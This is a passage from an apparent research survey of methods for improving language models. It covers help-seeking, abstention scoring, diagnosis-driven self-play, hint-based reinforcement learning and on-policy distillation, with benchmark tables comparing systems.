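| System | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Cost of eight attempts (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one question before starting | 14.0 | 34.1 | 0.9 |
| FlyBy-4B | 16.9 | 46.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 41.6 | 2.0 |
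| FlyBy-8B | 22.2 | 51.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.6 | 56.9 | 5.0 |

FlyBy-4B more than doubled its base model's pass@8 at a lower cost, and its pass@8 was 28.7% on problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The advisers don't seem to have revealed the answers, since Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 12.2% when it was given their replies but had to answer without extended reasoning.

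Asking one question before starting achieved about half of FlyBy-4B's gain in pass@8. Lee and colleagues attribute the rest to working on the problem first and finding out what is missing. This is plausible, especially since the difference was larger on harder problems. But the one-question version also had no special training and could use only the cheapest adviser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working on the problem first.

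FlyBy also buys the information again each time it needs it. Whether a system can retain what a teacher supplies is a separate question.

Without this kind of training, models are bad at deciding when to ask. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions. The models could either answer themselves or lose points to use an expert's answer. A right answer earned one point. At the highest deduction for waiting, 1.5 points, a model that used the expert's answer ended with −0.5 points or less even if the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly by itself got 0. The models still asked for help in 20.8% to 94.1% of these trials.

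The expert's accuracy also had little effect on how often the models requested help. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% increased the request rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, and lowered it for some models. Based on the models' measured confidence, the increase should have been 42 to 72 points. Fine-tuning reduced the score lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions under similar conditions. In a separate task, a simple external rule that compared expected scores also beat the models' own decisions. The rule did at least as well with a model's average accuracy as with its confidence on each question, so the confidence figures were of little use for identifying which questions needed help.

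Ordinary scoring may be part of the reason models guess instead of admitting ignorance, because it often gives a mistake and an abstention the same score. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, guessing is then always worthwhile. If a right answer instead scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, answering has the higher expected score only if the model has more than a 30% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining does control the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closer to finding out what is missing by training a model to decline unanswerable questions and then name the missing information or ask for clarification.

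A model can also practise judging its own limits in a nearly closed loop. In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), the model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, judges each one eight times, and earns a reward when its judgements agree. Over 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a self-consistency test rose from 33.6% to 43.1%, then levelled off. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can actually do the tasks, so a model that consistently overrated itself would score well. On an outside test of recognising unanswerable questions, its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. But that test covers questions that nobody can answer, and a teacher would need to know which questions this particular model can't answer.

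### Turning mistakes into practice problems

DiagEvo, introduced in *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), uses diagnosis to decide what a self-play system should practise next. It adds a separate model, the diagnostician, to the R-Zero loop. After each round of training, the diagnostician receives pairs of the solver's attempts at the same question. In each pair, one attempt agrees with the majority answer and serves as the reference, while the other disagrees and counts as a failure. The diagnostician finds the earliest step where their reasoning differs and describes the mistake in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the details of the question.

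For example, the solver had to find x in

log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3

Both attempts reached two candidates, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3. Only the reference attempt included the check that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the second candidate. The diagnostician recorded a failure to check candidate solutions against the original conditions. In the next round, the generator wrote a different problem that needed a similar check.

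DiagEvo stores these descriptions in a memory and counts how often each mistake recurs. Mistakes start as "active", and the generator targets the common ones more often. It also writes some questions freely, about a third in the second round, to find weaknesses not yet in the memory. Once the solver's answers to questions about a mistake agree with each other at least 70% of the time on average, the mistake becomes "mastered" and the generator stops targeting it directly. It can still combine a mastered mistake with an active one in the same problem, and a new failure makes the mistake active again.

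Wei and colleagues tested diagnosticians of three sizes. These are the results for an 8B solver, averaged over nine benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| R-Zero | 53.8 |
| DiagEvo, 4B diagnostician | 57.4 |
| DiagEvo, 30B diagnostician | 57.9 |
| DiagEvo, 235B diagnostician | 58.2 |

Making the diagnostician almost 60 times larger added only 0.8 points. Even the 4B version, half the size of the solver, produced most of the gain. This seriously challenges the idea that diagnosis needs a much more capable teacher. The diagnostician can compare two attempts and describe where they diverge without having to solve the problem. However, the diagnosticians had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas the solver started as a base model, so the 4B diagnostician may have been better at this job than the solver despite its size.

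Part of DiagEvo's improvement over R-Zero also came from a stricter filter, which discards questions when the two most common answers have similar numbers of votes. With this filter but no targeted questions, the solver averaged 69.5% in mathematics, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero and 72.3% for the full system. Diagnosis and targeting therefore account for about 2.8 of the 4.5 points gained.

Diagnosis delayed the stall but didn't prevent it. The full system peaked in its fifth round, then slipped to 72.0% and 71.4%. Without targeted questions, it peaked in the third round. DiagEvo can't detect this peak on its own and runs for a fixed number of rounds. Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to choose the best version afterwards. They suggest a future system could decide when to stop by tracking the list of active mistakes and how well the solver's answers agree. These signals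 are easy to collect, but neither would reveal a mistake that the solver makes consistently.

The same weakness affects the diagnoses, because the reference answer is only a pseudo-label. If most attempts at the logarithm problem had forgotten to check x > 5, the careful attempt would have counted as the failure, and the diagnostician would have had to explain what was wrong with it. On a test set of 200 generated questions, the solver's majority answers were right only 75% of the time after the fifth round, compared with 65% without the memory and the stricter filter. The diagnostician is told that the reference may be wrong, but it is not allowed to decide which attempt is correct.

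Other diagnostic systems avoid this problem by using known answers. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) uses a model to identify the type of error, its root cause and the step where the reasoning first went wrong. *Programming with Data* (2026) uses a model to attribute each error either to missing or confused knowledge or to weak reasoning. The known answers show which attempts failed, but the explanation for each failure is still the model's judgment. Lee and colleagues tested the diagnoses in FlyBy's training data more strictly, by supplying the supposedly missing information and keeping only the cases where it made the attempt succeed.

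### A stronger teacher that marks and rewrites

*Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger role to a fixed teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The system starts with 100 mathematics questions, and the solver tries each one eight times. The teacher marks the attempts, explains the errors, then rewrites the question to target a particular error and supplies a full solution. The solver learns to prefer correct attempts to incorrect ones. Meanwhile, a 32-billion-parameter model learns to imitate the teacher's rewriting so that the system can produce more problems with less compute.

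The rewritten problems can be quite close to the originals. In one example, the teacher turned a question about the greatest common divisor of 10! + 6 and 11! + 14 into one about 12! + 8 and 13! + 26. The same trick solves both problems, and both answers are 2. Problems this similar are good practice for a shaky skill but add little new knowledge.

If all eight attempts fail, the teacher solves the problem again to check its reference solution. It discards the problem if it can't reproduce the solution or if the question is ambiguous. This lets the system separate broken problems from hard ones, which Tool-R0 had no way to do. However, a teacher that makes the same mistake twice will keep a bad problem. For hard problems, the teacher's solution serves as the correct example in training, but the teacher writes no new variations until the solver starts to succeed. The diagnosis therefore concentrates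 on problems the solver already solves at least some of the time.

Over three stages, an 8B solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 56.1%, compared with 40.7% for training on a fixed set of synthetic problems. The last stage accounted for 14.4 points of this gain, whereas two other solvers improved more steadily, by 9.5 and 8.5 points in total. The teacher marked the answers, chose the practice and wrote the solutions, so we can't tell how much the diagnosis contributed. Wang and colleagues used the same teacher throughout, so we also can't tell whether its strength mattered.

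### Putting a stronger model in charge

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had an AI improver do the whole job of improvement, including deciding what to fix. The system to be improved was Qwen3.8-27B with a very simple harness, the software around a model that handles its prompts, tools and memory. The improver could rewrite the harness, train the model, or both. In the "Self" runs, the system improved itself, and each new version carried out the next round. In the "Teacher" runs, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, made the improvements and stayed unchanged.

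Every run had a budget of ten rounds of up to three hours each. In four of the seven tasks, the improver received either no particular goal or a broad one, such as better reasoning, and never saw a benchmark score. It had to find weaknesses and test its fixes by itself. The table shows the results, in percent, on the benchmarks that matched each goal.

| Goal | Benchmark | Start | Self | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
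|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 73.2 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| Open | AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Tool use | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |

The stronger models were not consistently better improvers and often made the system worse. The other three tasks named a benchmark and let the improver request scores on it, with similarly mixed results. Self did best on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computing tasks, with 18.0% against 13.5% for Sol and 6.7% for Astra. But Sol beat Self on AIME, 70.0% to 60.0%, and both teachers beat Self on SimpleQA's factual questions, where Self fell to 65.6%.

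Many of these differences are too small to mean much. AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and Self's gain on Terminal-Bench in the table is two tasks out of 89. Self's best AIME score, 70.0%, came from the run meant to improve tool use. Progress in one area also made the system worse in others. In the knowledge run, Self raised its SimpleQA score from 82% to 85% by changing the harness, then to 88% by training on 48 examples it had put together, but the final system scored 12.2 points lower on GPQA Diamond than it had at the start.

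The improvers also did very different amounts of work. In the four tasks without benchmark scores, Self used 24.9 to 29.0 of its 30 hours, Astra 3.9 to 7.0, and Sol about 1.2. In three of these tasks, Sol went through ten versions of the harness in little more than an hour, which left it a few minutes per version to find a weakness and test a fix. Neither teacher trained the model in these tasks, while Self did so in two of them. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may partly explain the results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that stronger models are bad at diagnosis, but it shows that a capable teacher with plenty of time may stop long before it has found what is missing.

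## Hints and partial solutions for problems the system never solves

When a diagnosis shows that the system can't solve a problem, the smallest intervention is to help with only part of it. A teacher supplies a hint or the first steps of a solution, the model finishes the problem, and the verifier grades the result as usual. The help only has to make success common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

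Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for how common that is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, and so gives a training signal, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight attempts gives a signal about 0.8% of the time. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, about 94% of groups give a signal. Too much help is also wasteful, because at a success rate of 99% only about 8% of groups do.

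The difficulty is that the model practises with the hint but has to manage without it afterwards.

### Adding a teacher's whole solution

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that avoids this difficulty by leaving the problem unchanged. For each problem, LUFFY groups seven attempts by the student with one complete solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The training step treats this solution as an eighth attempt.

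If the student's seven attempts all fail, the group's mean reward is 0.125 and the teacher's solution has an advantage of 0.875, since LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The teacher's advantage falls to 0.375 if four of the seven attempts succeed, and to zero if they all do. The teacher therefore has less influence on each problem as the student gets better at solving it.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the student wrote the text it learns from. When a teacher wrote it instead, the usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the student's probability of writing that token, divided by the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. A token the student would write only 1% of the time then has very little effect, even though such tokens are where the teacher does something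 unfamiliar. In early runs, the student mostly learned tokens it already found likely. They therefore replaced the weight x with x / (x + 0.1), which makes the update about eight times stronger for a 1% token and ten times weaker for a 90% token.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics benchmarks. It also successfully trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems that were too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. It has done worse when other researchers tested it, as a comparison below shows.

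### Starting partway through a solution

Another approach is to give the student the opening of a correct solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a reference solution that let the model succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts included this opening and an instruction to build on it, and the other half gave the same problems without help. The model learned only from text it wrote itself.

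These are the scores without any help, in percent. HMMT is a student mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
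| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Ordinary, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did surprisingly well on problems that were supposed to be out of reach, until the training set also included easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training improves the model on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of problems that earn none. Providing the opening of a solution lets the model earn rewards on hard problems too. The hard-problem scores come from the training problems themselves, so the HMMT scores are better evidence of general improvement.

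The student can supply the opening itself, without a better solver. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 problems that a version of Llama 3.1 8B had failed 512 times in a row, and kept sampling from the model until it solved each one. They cut each solution at three random points, 40% to 80% of the way through, and trained the same model to finish from those points as well as to solve the original problems.

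The model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 without openings rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. The method's lead over other methods generally widened with more attempts, reaching 28 points at pass@64, whereas sharpening would have narrowed it. The method also needed about half as much compute as the strongest competing method to reach the same training accuracy, even counting the search for solutions. Openings written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well as the model's own.

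### Hints only when every attempt fails

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, which provides less specific help. Before training, the model is given each problem with its answer, writes an explanation of why the answer is right, and condenses the explanation into a hint about the knowledge required. NuRL first uses ordinary GRPO until the model stops improving. From then on, if eight attempts at a problem all fail, the model tries eight more times, seven with the hint and one without. NuRL stops providing the hint once the model can sometimes solve the problem without it.

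Llama 3.2 3B averaged 35.9% across six benchmarks with ordinary GRPO, 37.5% with its own hints and 39.3% with hints from OpenAI's o4-mini. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-4B were 79.3%, 80.1% and 80.7%. Across three models, self-written hints produced roughly half the gain that o4-mini's hints did.

The more a hint revealed, the less it helped. Abstract hints worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then an explanation of the answer. Giving the answer itself worked worst, because the model learned to repeat it. Giving hints for every problem, instead of only those the model failed, lowered the score on MATH500 from 58.0% to 53.1%.

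Chen and colleagues also report that hints raise the model's upper limit. On GPQA Diamond, Llama's pass@1024 was 63.4% after ordinary GRPO and 95.2% after training with o4-mini's hints. But lucky guesses inflate this score far more than on AIME, because GPQA questions have only four options. The same hints raised pass@1 only from 28.0% to 28.4%, barely above chance, so the model may just have made more varied guesses. On MATH500, where guessing is much harder, pass@1024 was already 96.4% before training and the hints didn't raise it.

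Several later methods also step in when a whole group fails. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) adds hints from an outside teacher about the relevant knowledge, the plan or the solution. SAGE, from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has the student write hints at three levels of detail from a reference solution. Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a separate 4B model to write them. It sees the reference solution and one of the student's failed attempts, so its hints can change as the student's mistakes do. Xia and colleagues compared average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints:

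| Method | Source of help | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | None | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| LUFFY | Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| Scaf-GRPO | Hints from an outside teacher | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| SAGE | Hints by the student | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL | Hints by a trained 4B model | 24.6 | 44.2 |

LUFFY left the smaller model worse than it started, probably because DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too different from what the model would write itself. The two methods that used a stronger outside model did no better overall than the two that didn't. HiLL did outperform GRPO, but each of its training steps took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long. The HiLL paper also used the benchmark scores to choose which version of each HiLL model to report, which tends to inflate the result.

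### Whether the content of a hint matters

*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) used unrelated hints as a control, as Lee and colleagues did, but during training. Its mathematics problems had three parts, and the solutions to the first two served as a hint for the third. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 19.6% of new problems after training without hints, 21.7% after training with hints from other problems, 26.1% with the right hints in scrambled order, and 34.8% with the right hints in the right order. The test set had only 46 problems, so the difference between no hints and unrelated hints is a single problem, but two other models showed much the same pattern.

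*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found nothing comparable. Its prompts described how to set up each problem, and the researchers gradually removed these descriptions during training. The model clearly used the descriptions while they were there, but on new problems its final score was only 0.9 points above a control run's, well within the margin of error. A block of text with no useful content did about as well. On one benchmark, however, relevant hints beat a content-free checklist by 3.9 points.

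Part of a hint's effect may be the same for every problem. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) replaced hints with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, and recovered about half of the improvement from hints. If hints work partly by improving the model's general approach, that could explain why even imperfect or self-written hints are useful.

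### Why success may not carry over

Suppose the hotel-booking service from earlier has renamed a field, and a hint gives the new name. The student copies the name into the tool call and earns a reward. Training then makes the student better at using a name in the prompt, but gives it little reason to remember the name. A hint such as "try working backwards" is different, because the student might have thought of this itself and can do so later.

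Xia and colleagues turn this distinction into a measure called hint reliance. They take each correct solution that the student wrote with the hint and calculate

reliance = log(probability of the solution with the hint / probability without it)

They then prove that, with reliance averaged over these solutions,

success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint × exp(−reliance)

If the hinted success rate is 30% and the reliance is 1, the student must already succeed at least 11% of the time without the hint. But this inequality only describes the student at one moment and doesn't predict what it will learn. A hint that raises success from 0.1% to 30% must have a reliance of at least ln 300, or about 5.7, so any hint that makes a nearly unsolvable problem solvable scores badly at first. In practice, HiLL divides reliance by the length of the solution and uses the result as a rule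 of thumb to favor gentler hints.

The rule seems to help. Without it, Qwen2.5 7B's average fell from 44.2% to 42.7%, and the hints became longer and included more of the algebra. But it isn't foolproof. One of the two HiLL hints that the team prints as good examples gives the length of a diagonal as "just above 25", when it is exactly 25.

Even a model trained on hinted and plain versions together can do much worse without the hints. In the activation-steering study, removing the hints cut pass@8 on the training problems by 21.3 points for a 1.7B model and 8.1 for a 4B one. For QuestA, an earlier hint method, the drops were 27.3 and 10.8 points. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) found that hints let a model master its training examples in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but that it then did worse on distantly related problems.

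Some systems withdraw the help gradually. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large commercial model from Baidu, reveals part of a solution's reasoning and reduces the share over time:

share revealed = initial share × exp(−γ × step × initial pass@k)

Here γ sets how fast the share shrinks. The decline is fastest for problems the model could already sometimes solve. For a problem with an initial pass@k of zero, the exponent is zero, so the model never loses the help.

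Qu and colleagues explain successful transfer as stitching. The student learns to finish from the promising position that the opening provides, so without the opening it only has to reach a similar position on its own. Reasoning models make this transfer easier because they often revisit earlier steps, so their hinted solutions pass through positions they could have reached unaided. To test this, the team told the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the opening. The model then did better with the opening and worse without it, as the explanation predicts.

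Setlur and colleagues doubt that stitching is the full explanation, although Amrith Setlur worked on both studies. When they trained a model only on problems with openings, it also improved on the original problems. It also did more than copy the openings. On one problem, many of the openings used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, but the model gradually switched to another theorem that it had rarely used before, and it made the same switch when it had no opening. They attribute this to shared internal representations, meaning that the same parameters handle both versions of a problem, so training on one version also changes how the model handles the other.

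### Teachers that know more without being stronger

A model can also act as its own teacher if one copy has extra information. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains three copies of one model, an examiner, a student and a teacher, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The examiner links facts it has found into a question and keeps a record of its searches. The student sees only the question. The teacher also sees the record, which amounts to the solution in reverse, and scores each token the student writes. The student learns from these scores and from whether its final answer was right.

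The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so it is never a much more capable model. Its advantage comes from the order of the work, because it is easier to build a chain of facts than to trace it back from a question. The team varied what the teacher saw while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Information given to the teacher | Average over seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 37.9 |
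| The answer | 37.7 |
| The answer and the number of steps | 38.1 |
| Half of the search record | 39.0 |
| The full search record | 39.6 |

In π-Play, giving the teacher the answer didn't help it teach, but telling it how the question was built helped a little. Nearly half of the total gain came from seven more correct answers on Bamboogle, a 125-question benchmark. The clearer benefit was that the student reached its plateau sooner, though the plateau was barely higher. After one round, Qwen3-4B averaged 35.5% with π-Play and 31.4% with Dr. Zero, a similar system without a teacher. By the third round, the gap had shrunk to 0.6 points and π-Play had stopped improving.

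Other work on informed copies suggests that being able to solve a problem is different from being able to teach it. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7B teacher with a reference solution rescued 77% of the student's failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student itself. A teacher given an unrelated solution had no advantage. But the student can't see the reference solution. If two problems look alike to the student so far and the teacher recommends a different next step in each, the student can only learn a mixture of the two steps, which may leave it less certain than before.

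*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that, in tests on three sizes of Qwen3, teachers that saw only the problem often taught at least as well as teachers that also saw the solution. The largest gains came from letting the teacher reason at length while the student answered without visible reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes cases in which giving the teacher extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms, because a teacher that knows the answer stops hesitating and exploring alternatives.

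A copy of the student can therefore be a useful teacher if it has a reference solution, a record of how the question was made, or one of the student's own lucky successes. Each of these is something the student lacks when it faces the problem, and in most of these experiments that includes a known answer. Stronger models can also write better hints, as o4-mini did for NuRL. Qu and colleagues expect that hints may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. The student may then have to learn directly from the teacher's text, even though imitating full solutions gave the worst results in their experiments.

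## Training on a teacher's output: which knowledge and skills transfer

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs or probabilities. In the simplest version, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them token by token. Unlike a hint, a complete answer shows the student text it might never have written itself. But the student only practises continuing the teacher's text, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

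In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer instead of the teacher, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. π-Play's informed copy taught this way. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3, GLM-5 and MiMo among the large models whose developers use the method, in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

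### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure of the distance between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. If T(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v and S(v) is the student's, then, summing over all tokens,

forward KL = Σ T(v) × ln(T(v) / S(v))

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mostly penalises text that the student tends to write and the teacher wouldn't. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text amounts to minimising forward KL, while on-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL.

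The difference matters most when the student doesn't know something. Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001, and each spreads the rest evenly over the nine wrong answers. Training works by adjusting logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The pull on a token's logit is

forward pull = T(v) − S(v)

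reverse pull = S(v) × (ln(T(v) / S(v)) + total reverse KL)

For the right answer, the forward pull is 0.99 − 0.001, or about 0.99. The reverse pull is only 0.001 × (6.9 + 4.6), or about 0.011, even though the total reverse KL is large, at about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reverse pulls on the nine wrong answers are smaller still. The student is far from the teacher, but the reverse KL is almost flat around the student, so it gives training very little direction.

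The same calculation for other starting points shows when reverse KL works well:

| Student's probability for the right answer | Forward pull | Reverse pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.14 |

Reverse KL works well for strengthening an answer the student already gives fairly often but is very bad at introducing a new one. Many implementations also save compute by scoring only the token the student wrote at each position. A student that gives the right answer 0.1% of the time would then get a direct score for it about once in a thousand attempts.

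### New skills and new facts

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested this with facts that no model could guess or work out. Each fact was a table of 100 random digits, one for each pair of digits. To apply a table to 1234 and 5678, a model looks up 1 with 5, then 2 with 6, and so on, and writes down the four results. The tables never appeared in the prompt, so the model had to have memorised them.

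The skill was combining several lookups in the right order. Writing ∘₁ for "apply table 1", a short chain and a short tree look like this:

chain: ((a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c) ∘₃ d

tree: (a ∘₁ b) ∘₃ (c ∘₂ d)

In a chain, each step uses the result just before it, while a tree requires the model to work out one branch, then another, and then go back for the first branch's result. The real problems had seven steps.

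Tang and Yang first trained a student on 20 tables and on chains. They then made teachers from copies of this student. One learned five new tables, one learned trees using only the old tables, and one learned both. An unchanged copy served as a control. Since each teacher started as a copy, its only advantage over the student was the extra training, which brought it close to 100% on whatever it had learned.

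These are the averages for four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, after on-policy distillation with reverse KL:

| Test | One attempt (%) | At least one success in 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with shapes not used in any training | 79.10 | 88.11 |
| Single lookups in the new tables | 13.12 | 15.74 |
| Chains of lookups in the new tables | 0.54 | 2.58 |

With the control teacher, students got 0.72% on the trees and 0.03% on the single lookups. Most of the skill transferred, and it worked on new tree shapes. The facts mostly didn't transfer, and sampling 32 times hardly helped.

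Tang and Yang then varied the direction of the KL divergence and who wrote the text. These are the scores on single lookups, in percent:

| Model | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95 | 54.10 | 54.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.95 | 94.10 | 93.00 |

For facts, accuracy depended heavily on the direction of the KL divergence and hardly at all on whether the student wrote the text. For trees, letting the student write the text improved accuracy in three of four comparisons. ToDi, a hybrid method that mixes the two directions separately for each token, did best on both tests with Qwen3-4B, at 64.3% for facts and 86.4% for trees. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because on-policy distillation can teach facts if it uses forward KL.

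The scoring also exaggerates the failure, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If errors in the digits were independent, a score of 10.95% would mean that the student got about 58% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. The errors may not be independent, since a student could learn one table well and another not at all. But the paper's example of a wrong answer, 0135 instead of 8135, has three of the four digits right.

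Tang and Yang attribute the result to the weak pull on tokens the student almost never writes. This can't fully explain what happened in their experiment. With only ten digits, a student that was guessing would give the right one a probability of around 0.1, where the reverse pull is still fairly strong. The explanation requires students that start out confident in wrong digits, but by the end of training, Tang and Yang's students were spreading probability over digits they couldn't tell apart. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap, since distillation used a learning rate 33 times lower than the teachers' own training did.

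All four models had presumably seen many nested brackets before the experiment began, so learning to follow them with these tables may have been closer to reviving an old skill than to acquiring a new one.

The team also ran a more realistic test with Qwen3-4B, using 809 questions about facts from 2026 and 201 competition mathematics problems. Each subject had its own teacher:

| Model | Facts from 2026 (%) | Mathematics (%) |
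|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25 | 17.41 |
| Teacher for that subject | 84.55 | 43.78 |
| Student after distillation | 9.64 | 23.88 |

The distillation used the same 809 questions as the test, so the student could have learned the answers, but it still got slightly worse. The evidence about mathematics is weaker. The gain is 13 problems out of 201, only a quarter of the gap to the teacher, and the student taught by the facts teacher also gained four. Tang and Yang didn't repeat this test with forward KL, so their results don't show whether forward KL would have transferred the real facts.

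### A teacher with the source in front of it

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict all this. It used on-policy distillation to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student whose prompt also contained a Wikipedia article and a worked answer to the question. The student saw only the question.

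They tested the result with direct questions, counting an answer as correct only if every detail was right, and with indirect ones such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025:

| Method | Direct questions (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
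| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

After training, the student knew the facts nearly as well as a model that could look them up. Its results on the indirect questions are more impressive, because they show that it could use the facts in ways the training questions didn't cover.

The direction of the KL divergence may explain much of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. But the algorithm in their appendix uses the reverse formula, so it isn't certain which direction produced the 89%. Among other differences, Shenfeld and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters, whereas Tang and Yang trained small add-on layers.

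This method needed outside help even though the teacher wasn't a stronger model. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers, and when the teacher saw only the article, the student's score on direct questions fell to 75%. The student also has to be good at using what it reads. On a set of science questions, self-distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by seven points for a 14B model and four points for a 7B model, but did worse for a 3B model. Small models, which stall soonest in self-play, may therefore benefit least from this method.

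As a side effect, students sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because their teacher had been given one. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

### Learning a manual by heart

The hotel-booking service that renamed a field poses a similar problem. The documentation contains the new name, but the model still has to learn it. *SE-BENCH* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning with NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. It gives 268 NumPy functions nonsense names, such as "kocito" for the function that takes a mean, and rewrites the documentation to match. The tasks are easy, but no one can solve them without knowing the new names.

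In training, the model could read the documentation while it wrote solutions. In the test, it had to manage without. The researchers tried leaving the documentation in the prompt during the training step and taking it out. These are Qwen3-8B's scores on new tasks, in percent:

| Training | Tasks with one function | Tasks with several |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, documentation left in | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, documentation taken out | 39.6 | 11.6 |
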